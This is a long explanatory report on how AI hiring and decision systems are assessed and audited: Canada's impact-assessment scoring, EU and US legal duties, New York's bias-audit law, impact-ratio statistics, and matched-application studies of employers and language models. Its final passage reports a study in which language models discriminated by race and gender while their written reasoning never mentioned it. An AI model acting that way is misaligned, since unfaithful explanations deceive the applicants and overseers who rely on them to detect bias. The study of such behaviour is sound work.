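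Error rates also can't reveal harms that a system causes when it works correctly. A productivity monitor may record every pause accurately and still exhaust the packers. The report calls this the "specification dilemma": a system can do harm when it fails to work as specified, but also when it works exactly as specified.

All measurement relies on stand-ins, and Metcalf and colleagues don't propose to stop measuring. But doctors can use blood pressure to judge the risk of a stroke because they have checked for decades that the two go together, while few people have checked whether the gap in a screening tool's error rates tracks what happens to applicants. Assessors should therefore identify the harms first, preferably with the people who would suffer them, and only then choose what to measure.

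### How Canada's tool works

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment uses answers to a questionnaire to assign duties similar to legal ones. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must complete the assessment whenever software makes or helps to make a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department that uses AI to screen job applicants' résumés has to complete one even if an official makes the final choice, but a private bank would not have to.

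The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, works as follows.

1. Staff answer 65 questions about risk, which yield a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by impact on people and the environment (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).
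2. They answer 41 questions about mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage those risks. These yield up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as bias checks, audit trails and a way to appeal.
3. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four impact levels.
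5. The level determines the department's duties.

| Level | Score | Can the system decide without a human? | Minimum number of expert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Yes | 0 |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Yes | 1 |
| III: high | 51–75% | No | 1 |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | No | 2 |

The rule on human decisions comes from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive also requires the head of the department to approve a Level III system and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which contains amendments drafted in November 2024, kept both rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) gives the numbers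 of reviewers.

Suppose a department's résumé screen has a raw score of 90. That is 53.3% of 169, so the screen is at Level III and a person must make the final decision about each applicant. The department then declares mitigation measures worth 62 points, or 80.5% of 77. The resulting 15% deduction lowers the score to 76.5, which is 45.3% of 169. The screen is now at Level II and can reject applicants on its own. With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), it would have stayed at Level III. Any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 can move from Level III to Level II in the same way.

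This calculation assumes that the percentage is the current score divided by 169, which the secretariat implies but doesn't spell out. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials manage a workload of claims are consistent with this assumption. They show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. Thirty points out of 169 is 17.8%, which is within Level I, whereas 30% would be Level II.

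The deduction gives departments a reason to build an appeals process or keep an audit trail, and an applicant may be better off with an automatic decision she can easily appeal than with one that a hurried official has barely checked. But departments earn the points for measures they say they have, and the applicant loses her guarantee of a human decision whether or not those measures work.

Consultation is worth only 10 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 on the other questions, five more than it needs. Staff who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where that option earns no credit, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

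Expert reviewers provide some protection against departments underestimating a system's risk. They first check the department's answers against the available information, and if they find a discrepancy, they pause the review until the department has dealt with it. However, Level I systems get no review, so a department that underestimates the risk enough to place its system at Level I avoids the check that might have exposed the mistake. The deduction alone can move a system with a raw score between 44 and 49 from Level II to Level I. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, includes Canada's tool among those that rely on self-assessment.

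### Duties in Europe, Colorado and California

EU law contains four relevant duties, which differ a great deal in whom they bind.

| Duty | Who must act | What they must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, including private employers | Assess high-risk processing before it starts | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
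| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers that use high-risk AI at work | Tell workers and their representatives beforehand | 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Digital labour platforms | Evaluate effects on workers at least every two years | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

The broadest requirement is Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which calls for a *data protection impact assessment* when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One of its examples is systematic, extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects on people. Software that scores every applicant to a bank fits that description well. The bank must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. It has to seek the views of the people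 concerned only "where appropriate", and it doesn't have to publish the result.

The *fundamental rights impact assessment* in Article 27 of the AI Act comes closer to evaluating effects on people other than users. An operator must say which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms they risk, how humans will oversee it and what the operator will do if those harms occur. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 binds public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and operators of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, but not ordinary private employers. A private bank would therefore have to assess software that scores loan applicants, but not software that scores job applicants. A public hospital would have to assess the software it uses to screen job applicants.

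Article 26(7) does cover private employers, but it requires them only to tell workers about a system, not to forecast or measure its effects. The value of this notice depends on what workers can do with the information. A works council with bargaining rights can demand a forecast, while staff without a union may learn only that monitoring is about to start.

The European Union delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules for both providers and deployers because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Only one of the harmonised standards had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Some systems may remain exempt for longer. According to a recital in the amending regulation, a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type without the new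 obligations, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring screen first sold in 2026 could therefore be sold to new employers in 2029 without meeting those obligations.

The Platform Work Directive requires the most, but it covers only a small part of the workforce. Platforms such as ride-hailing companies must evaluate how individual decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect the people who work through the platform, including their working conditions and equal treatment. They must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Because it covers decisions already taken, it can show whether the platform's earlier forecast was right. The Quality Jobs Act could bring wider rules. The European Commission began consulting unions and employers on it in December 2025, and algorithmic management was among the topics.

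Colorado tried to require impact assessments from private employers through its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. It required operators of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to assess the risk of discrimination every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, giving itself another session to rework it. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as a model than as a guide to Colorado employers' current obligations.

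California's SB 947 of 2026 relies on a human check of automated decisions about workers instead of measuring their effects. The two approaches catch different problems. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer for long pauses that were really caused by a broken scanner. A manager who looks into her case can discover this, but an impact assessment from the previous year could not reveal it. If the software instead penalises pregnant workers slightly more than others, a manager who reviews one file at a time may find each recommendation reasonable, and the pattern will be visible only to someone who compares the groups. A human check also protects nobody if the manager approves recommendations without examining them.

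### Whether assessments find real harms

There is little evidence on whether impact assessments work. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, ran a classroom study because several prominent assessment forms had been released without any public test of whether they worked. In March 2023, 38 students on a course about AI and society joined an 80-minute online session in teams of three or four. Each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the product's users.

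Each team completed one of three impact assessment forms, from Canada, Microsoft, or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed a lifelike video chatbot that people could use for any purpose, and the other half assessed the same technology as a tool for first-round job interviews. Students answered a questionnaire before and after the exercise.

| Average rating, out of 5 | Before | After |
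|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine-learning experts | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Some now named effects on people who would never use it, including job losses from automation, which nobody had listed beforehand. The form's wording affected what they noticed. Microsoft's form contains a prompt about stereotyping, and five students who had completed it listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, while no student with another form did.

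That is decent evidence that a questionnaire can widen what people think about, but weaker evidence that the questionnaire caused the change, because no team spent the 80 minutes discussing the product without one. The sample was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance. They also warn that students lack the experience of people who work in hiring. In addition, the teams assessing the interview tool had someone to speak for users but nobody whose stated role was to speak for applicants.

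The students' criticisms may be more useful than their ratings. Several who used Canada's form couldn't tell how their answers produced the score. One pointed out that many mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed, with no requirements for its content. This is a serious problem for the 62-point résumé screen, because a weak in-house procedure could earn the point that moves it from Level III to Level II.

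In the later paper *Farsight* (2024), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues tested a tool for people building prototypes with language models. The tool displayed news of related AI incidents and suggested possible uses, stakeholders and harms. In a study with 42 participants, those who had used it became better at identifying potential harms on their own. Like the classroom study, this one measured what people could imagine. Neither study followed a real system to find out which of the imagined harms occurred, so neither shows how far an operator can trust a completed assessment.

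### The charge that assessments are paperwork

One objection with some force is that an organisation that wants to use a system will write whatever assessment allows it to. Data & Society lists "obfuscation through bureaucracy" among the things an impact assessment can mean to those involved, and under the scoring in Canada's tool, declaring one measure can remove a duty. Supporters have three main replies.

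Publishing an impact assessment is the easiest check on it. Canadian departments must publish their final results online, so outsiders can look up a claims system's score of 30 points and dispute it. A warehouse worker in Germany has no such right to read her employer's data protection impact assessment. But publication deters only if somebody reads the assessment and can act on it, and a rejected applicant may never learn that it exists.

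An outside forum is a body, such as a regulator, court or works council, that can question the operator and impose consequences. Canada's expert review only partly meets this description. The secretariat's guide allows researchers from labour unions and advocacy groups to serve as reviewers, and recommends that departments include people from affected groups where possible. But the department selects the reviewers, can publish a summary instead of the full review, and may reject recommendations if it gives reasons. How much difference consultation makes in practice is a separate empirical question.

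The most convincing reply is to compare the forecast with what happened. Suppose an assessment of the résumé screen listed eight possible harms, and two years later three of them have occurred, along with two that nobody listed. The assessors foresaw three of the five actual harms, or 60%. The two they missed are the clearest evidence against the assessment. The five predictions that didn't come true are harder to interpret, because the assessors may have been wrong or the department may have prevented those harms, which is the purpose of an assessment.

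Few operators keep records that would allow this comparison. The amendments that the Government of Canada drafted in 2024 would help by requiring departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system, and to correct the problems they find. The amendments do not specifically require departments to publish those records, so an applicant who wanted to check the forecast would still depend on the department to release them.

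## Bias audits of hiring tools

A bias audit of a hiring tool checks whether the tool recommends people from some groups less often than people from others. The auditor needs to know how many people in each group applied and how many the tool recommended, but not how the tool works. This is far less information than it takes to check the forecasts in an impact assessment. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

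### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool recommends or the employer advances. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men. Under the four-fifths rule, from 1978 US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out.

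The ratio ignores how many people applied. If a tool recommends four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75, but one more woman would make the groups equal. The two-sample z-test takes numbers into account:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if the tool favoured neither group. In that case, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors usually call a gap statistically significant when z is outside that range. By convention, a gap counts as adverse impact when it is significant and the ratio is below 0.8.

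The four-fifths rule and the z-test can disagree. The rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) include an invented audit in which a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of selection rates is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but z is about 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio is 0.79 compared with White men, the most selected group, but z is only 0.9, and selecting one more of them would raise the ratio to 0.90. An auditor who looked only for ratios below 0.8 would flag the result for the 17 women but not the result for the 390 Black applicants. With very large samples, the z-test becomes oversensitive. If a tool recommends 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5 although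 the ratio is 0.98.

### Adverse impact, intent and validity

Adverse impact is a difference in results between groups, whatever caused it. Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. A tool's validity is how well its scores predict job performance.

A valid test can have adverse impact. For example, a lifting test for warehouse packers might predict performance well and still select women at a much lower rate than men. A lottery has no validity, but over many applicants it selects every group at about the same rate. A manager who rejects one applicant because she is Black discriminates intentionally, even though one rejection among thousands barely changes the ratio of selection rates between groups.

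A good impact ratio can result from unequal treatment. Suppose a vendor finds that its tool recommends too few women and adds five points to every woman's score. The ratio rises because the tool now treats applicants differently by sex. An audit of race and sex can also miss deliberate exclusion on other grounds, such as age. Wright and colleagues note that the first algorithmic hiring case the EEOC settled, in 2023, involved software that automatically screened out all older applicants.

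Equal ratios also don't show that a tool judges people accurately. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) make this point in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, drawing on their work at the audit company Eticas. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software by Zhao and Wei (2026), likewise treats predictive performance and the risk of unfair allocation as separate claims. Both matter to applicants, because someone rejected by a tool that predicts nothing has lost a chance for no good reason, whichever group they belong to.

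Adverse impact is a reason to investigate a tool's validity. The employer has a serious defence if the scores predict performance well and no equally good method selects people from different groups at more even rates, but it has no defence if the scores don't predict performance at all.

### How totals can hide adverse impact

In the following invented example, a bank uses one tool to screen applicants for two jobs.

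| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 500 of 800 (62.5%) | 0.78 | 4.7 |
| Job B | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| Both jobs | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 1.00 | −3.6 |

Both jobs show adverse impact against Black applicants. But an auditor who combined the data from both jobs would find that the tool recommends Black applicants *more* often, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

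This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most Black applicants applied for Job A, where everyone's chances were better, and most White applicants applied for Job B. The tool recommended 66% of all applicants for Job A and only 38% for Job B. The totals therefore mix the tool's treatment of each group with the jobs that each group applied for.

The auditor can avoid this by comparing people within each job and then adding up the differences. If the tool had recommended as many people for each job as it did, but at equal rates across racial groups, it would have recommended 604 Black applicants (528 for Job A and 76 for Job B), which is 44 more than it did. The Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the results from both jobs, gives a z of about 5.1 for this shortfall.

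Pooling can also make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose it recommends 66% of both groups for Job A and 38% of both groups for Job B, but this time 800 of the 1,000 White applicants want Job A and 800 of the 1,000 Black applicants want Job B. The overall rates are 60.4% and 43.6%, a ratio of 0.72, although the tool treats the groups equally in each job. The bank might still ask why so few Black applicants applied for Job A, but a new screening tool wouldn't change that.

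Splitting the data further makes bias harder to tell from chance. If an employer has 100 vacancies with 20 applicants each, any one vacancy has too few applicants to show the difference, so it helps to add up the shortfalls across all the vacancies.

### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

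The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a bank is covered if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not if it weights the score and an interview equally. Applicants can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether a bank must have its software audited.

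An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor can commission one audit for many customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and computes each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above that median. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates. In the City of New York's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. The law doesn't require any figures on age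 or disability.

The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

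The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet, and the city hasn't set a test of statistical significance. A bank could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, because the city's guidance says that the results don't oblige an employer to do anything under this law. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but this law's own penalties are for missing audits and notices. They are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

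### Few published audits

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with openings in New York.

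The study found no audit report for 95% of employers, but it doesn't show how many of them broke the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report where nobody could find it, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation because they don't know whether the law applied. They also can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers needed an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

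The published ratios looked good, with only nine of 386 below 0.8. But employers choose whether to publish, and those with poor results have a reason not to. The maximum penalty for not publishing is in theory $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In interviews for a companion study, audit providers said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are recollections, but they make it unsafe to treat published audits as typical.

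Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This figure isn't comparable with nine in 386, because it is a share of audits rather than of ratios. The city's example audit of a selection tool contains 23 ratios. If 2% of ratios were below 0.8 and they were scattered at random, more than a third of such audits would contain at least one. The share of audits with a low ratio therefore exaggerates how common low ratios are, and some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups.

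### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

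The 17 potential violations have not been proven. They also come from companies that had published something, so they don't show how many employers ignored the law altogether.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because most of the test complaints didn't get through and applicants who never learn that a tool scored them don't know to complain.

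The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Enforcement may nevertheless be getting tougher. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive action from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and mentions increased funding and staffing. The alert describes the department's work in general, so it isn't evidence that any employer has paid a penalty over a hiring tool.

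### Scores above the median

Even a perfectly enforced audit could miss bias in a scoring tool, because New York's measure assumes the employer advances the top half of applicants, and few employers advance exactly half. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, examine other cut-offs. Let R(q) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a share q of all applicants. New York's measure is R(0.5).

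In one of their constructed examples, two groups both average 50 points, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points in the first group and 14 in the second. Half of each group scores above 50, so the median measure gives a ratio of 1. Suppose also that the groups are the same size and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, about one applicant in seven. The employer then interviews 24% of the second group and under 5% of the first, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.2.

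The same problem appeared in data from a recruitment company that had used ten models to score 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. Filippi and colleagues compared the median measure with the ratio at that cut-off for each model, once by sex and once by ethnicity. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, only one of the two measures fell below 0.8 for some group, and in three of those the ratio was below 0.8 but the median measure was not. The company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where one might expect the two measures to agree. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could see larger differences between them.

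Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, suggest two replacements: the average of R(q) over all values of q, and the share of values of q at which R(q) is at least 0.8. Both measures would catch the example above. Both also count cut-offs that nobody would use, such as rejecting only the worst 3% of applicants, but the proposal allows auditors to give realistic cut-offs more weight.

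The median is useful when a vendor sells one tool to many employers with different cut-offs, because it gives them a common figure. But once an employer has chosen its cut-off, the ratio at that cut-off is what matters to its applicants, and an auditor can report it alongside the median measure with little extra work.

### Missing and borrowed data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and New York doesn't let auditors infer them from names or other clues. Of the 116 audits in the collection, 83% lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included.

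Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing demographic data could change a selection rate. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x more applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x). At the lower limit, all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them. At the upper limit, they all belong to the group and the tool selected them. In the city's hypothetical audit, 250 people are of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, or 27% to 66%. With the White rate unchanged, the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate, reported as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

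By this method, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown people almost certainly don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even that leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits that some employers present as proof of fairness.

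Auditors are allowed to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reports that Wright and colleagues studied omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exclusion. But one ratio for a tiny group can't reveal much, as the 17 women in the city's example show. The rules still require auditors to publish an excluded group's number of applicants and its rate, so researchers could combine these figures across many audits until the numbers were large enough to test.

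An audit may also describe other employers' applicants. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of job, and an employer using the tool for the first time can rely entirely on data from others. This permits the same mixing that hid the adverse impact in Jobs A and B. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit, and for 62% of audits they struggled to identify the job. They found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share the same underlying results. Auditors can use test data when real data are too scarce, and one audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator, which provide no evidence of how the tool treats real people.

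### Disparities behind equal totals in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows what an auditor can find with access to detailed records from a public employment service. Barcelona Activa, a city council agency, matches jobseekers with employers' vacancies. Its staff choose search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns candidates' profiles, and the staff then draw up a shortlist for the employer. The study analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

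Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the shortlists were less even.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
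| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time work, but worse when competing for better-paid and full-time work. The gaps behind all three ratios below 1 are statistically significant. The records also included nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed this absence, because selection rates can be calculated only for people in the pool.

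Galdón-Clavell probably goes too far in arguing that a New York-style audit would have cleared the system. The agency's figures show parity in hires but gaps in shortlisting. New York's formula counts people who move forward at the stage where the tool is used, so it might have picked up part of the gap. The hiring totals are also less dependable than the shortlisting figures, because the agency doesn't systematically record what employers decide after they receive a shortlist.

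The study can't establish whether the platform or the staff caused the gaps. TalentClue's ranking method was secret even from the agency, and nobody recorded which search terms the staff had used. The data also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of records don't list gender. The pattern is good evidence that women fared worse in part of the system, but not that software discriminated against them.

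The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, shrinking from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same years, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall. Even so, an audit from 2017 would have been a poor guide to the results in 2022. Galdón-Clavell, who founded the audit company Eticas, recommends continuous monitoring, a service that audit companies can sell.

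### The case for simple audits

Despite these faults, the impact ratio has an advantage over most measures of fairness because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Employers rarely have that information about people they rejected. Because every auditor uses nearly the same formula and categories, researchers can also compare tools from different vendors. Gerchick and colleagues did so and found that all the low ratios in their collection involved race or combinations of race and sex, and none involved sex alone.

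The audits should also be fairly cheap, since they need little more than counts of applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell auditing software, write that it does the work for a fraction of the price of a manual audit. There is little independent evidence on costs, but the arithmetic takes minutes once the data are in order.

Compulsory audits can also put pressure on vendors, even though New York's law places no duties on them. A bank that needs an audit every year has a reason to prefer a vendor that can supply the data and show respectable ratios. Wright and colleagues, who are among the law's sharper critics, think its most likely benefit is that employers have to measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on how the employer chooses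 people now.

The law doesn't require employers to report on that alternative, so an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 can't know whether the bank's recruiters would have had a ratio of 0.9 or 0.6. Wright and colleagues want employers to report on the alternative too. The formula also works on human decisions, so a bank that has kept its recruiters' past decisions and the applicants' demographic data could publish both ratios.

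## Testing hiring systems with matched or altered applications

A matched-application test compares how an employer or hiring software treats applications that differ only in one attribute, such as the applicant's name. The tester either sends the applications to real vacancies and waits for replies, or gives them to the software and reads the scores. With enough pairs to rule out chance, the tester can conclude that the attribute caused any difference in treatment.

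A bias audit of records measures whether groups fare differently, for whatever reason, while a matched test checks whether the attribute itself changes a decision. Their results can differ. Suppose a bank's hiring screen marks applicants down for career gaps, which more women than men have. Women will then have a lower selection rate, but changing "Peter" to "Anna" on a résumé will make no difference if the screen doesn't use names. Another screen might take points off every woman's score while the women who apply happen to be better qualified. Selection rates could then be equal, and only the matched test would find the penalty.

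*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) used both methods on the same applications. After calculating impact ratios, the researchers made eight versions of each real applicant's file, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Comparing these versions was meant to separate bias in the models from differences in qualifications, and it showed that race and gender influenced the ratings to some degree.

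### The largest test of employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies. They aimed for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy up to four pairs of applications. In each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one application and a distinctively White name to the other. They also randomised age, education and work history, so any other differences between the paired applications were due to chance.

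Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other characteristics. At these rates, an applicant with a Black name would have to send about 109 applications to get as many replies as an applicant with a White name gets from 100.

The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should mislabel at most about one of them.

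Men and women heard back equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied more across companies than the racial gap, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points compared with 1.9.

### Language models that read résumés

Researchers can have a language model judge thousands of applications without wasting a recruiter's time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance candidates for 6,006 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was Black or White.

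| Model | Release | Pairs where only the White name advanced | Pairs where only the Black name advanced | Gap in points (positive favours White names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

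The gap is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12%. This is almost the same as the gap among human employers, although the model advanced 91% of candidates and the employers contacted 24%. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 percentage points. Favouring Black or female candidates is still discrimination, and a White man who loses an interview because of it has as valid a complaint as anyone else would.

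Names may affect individual decisions even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two profiles different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, but the differences nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs. Either way, one of two people with the same qualifications could be rejected while the other is not.

Models can also behave differently when a prompt resembles a real employer's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés with altered names and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for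 one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

Asking three leading models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers read the model's reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and none of it acknowledged the signal. A recruiter who checks a model's explanations for bias could therefore miss it.

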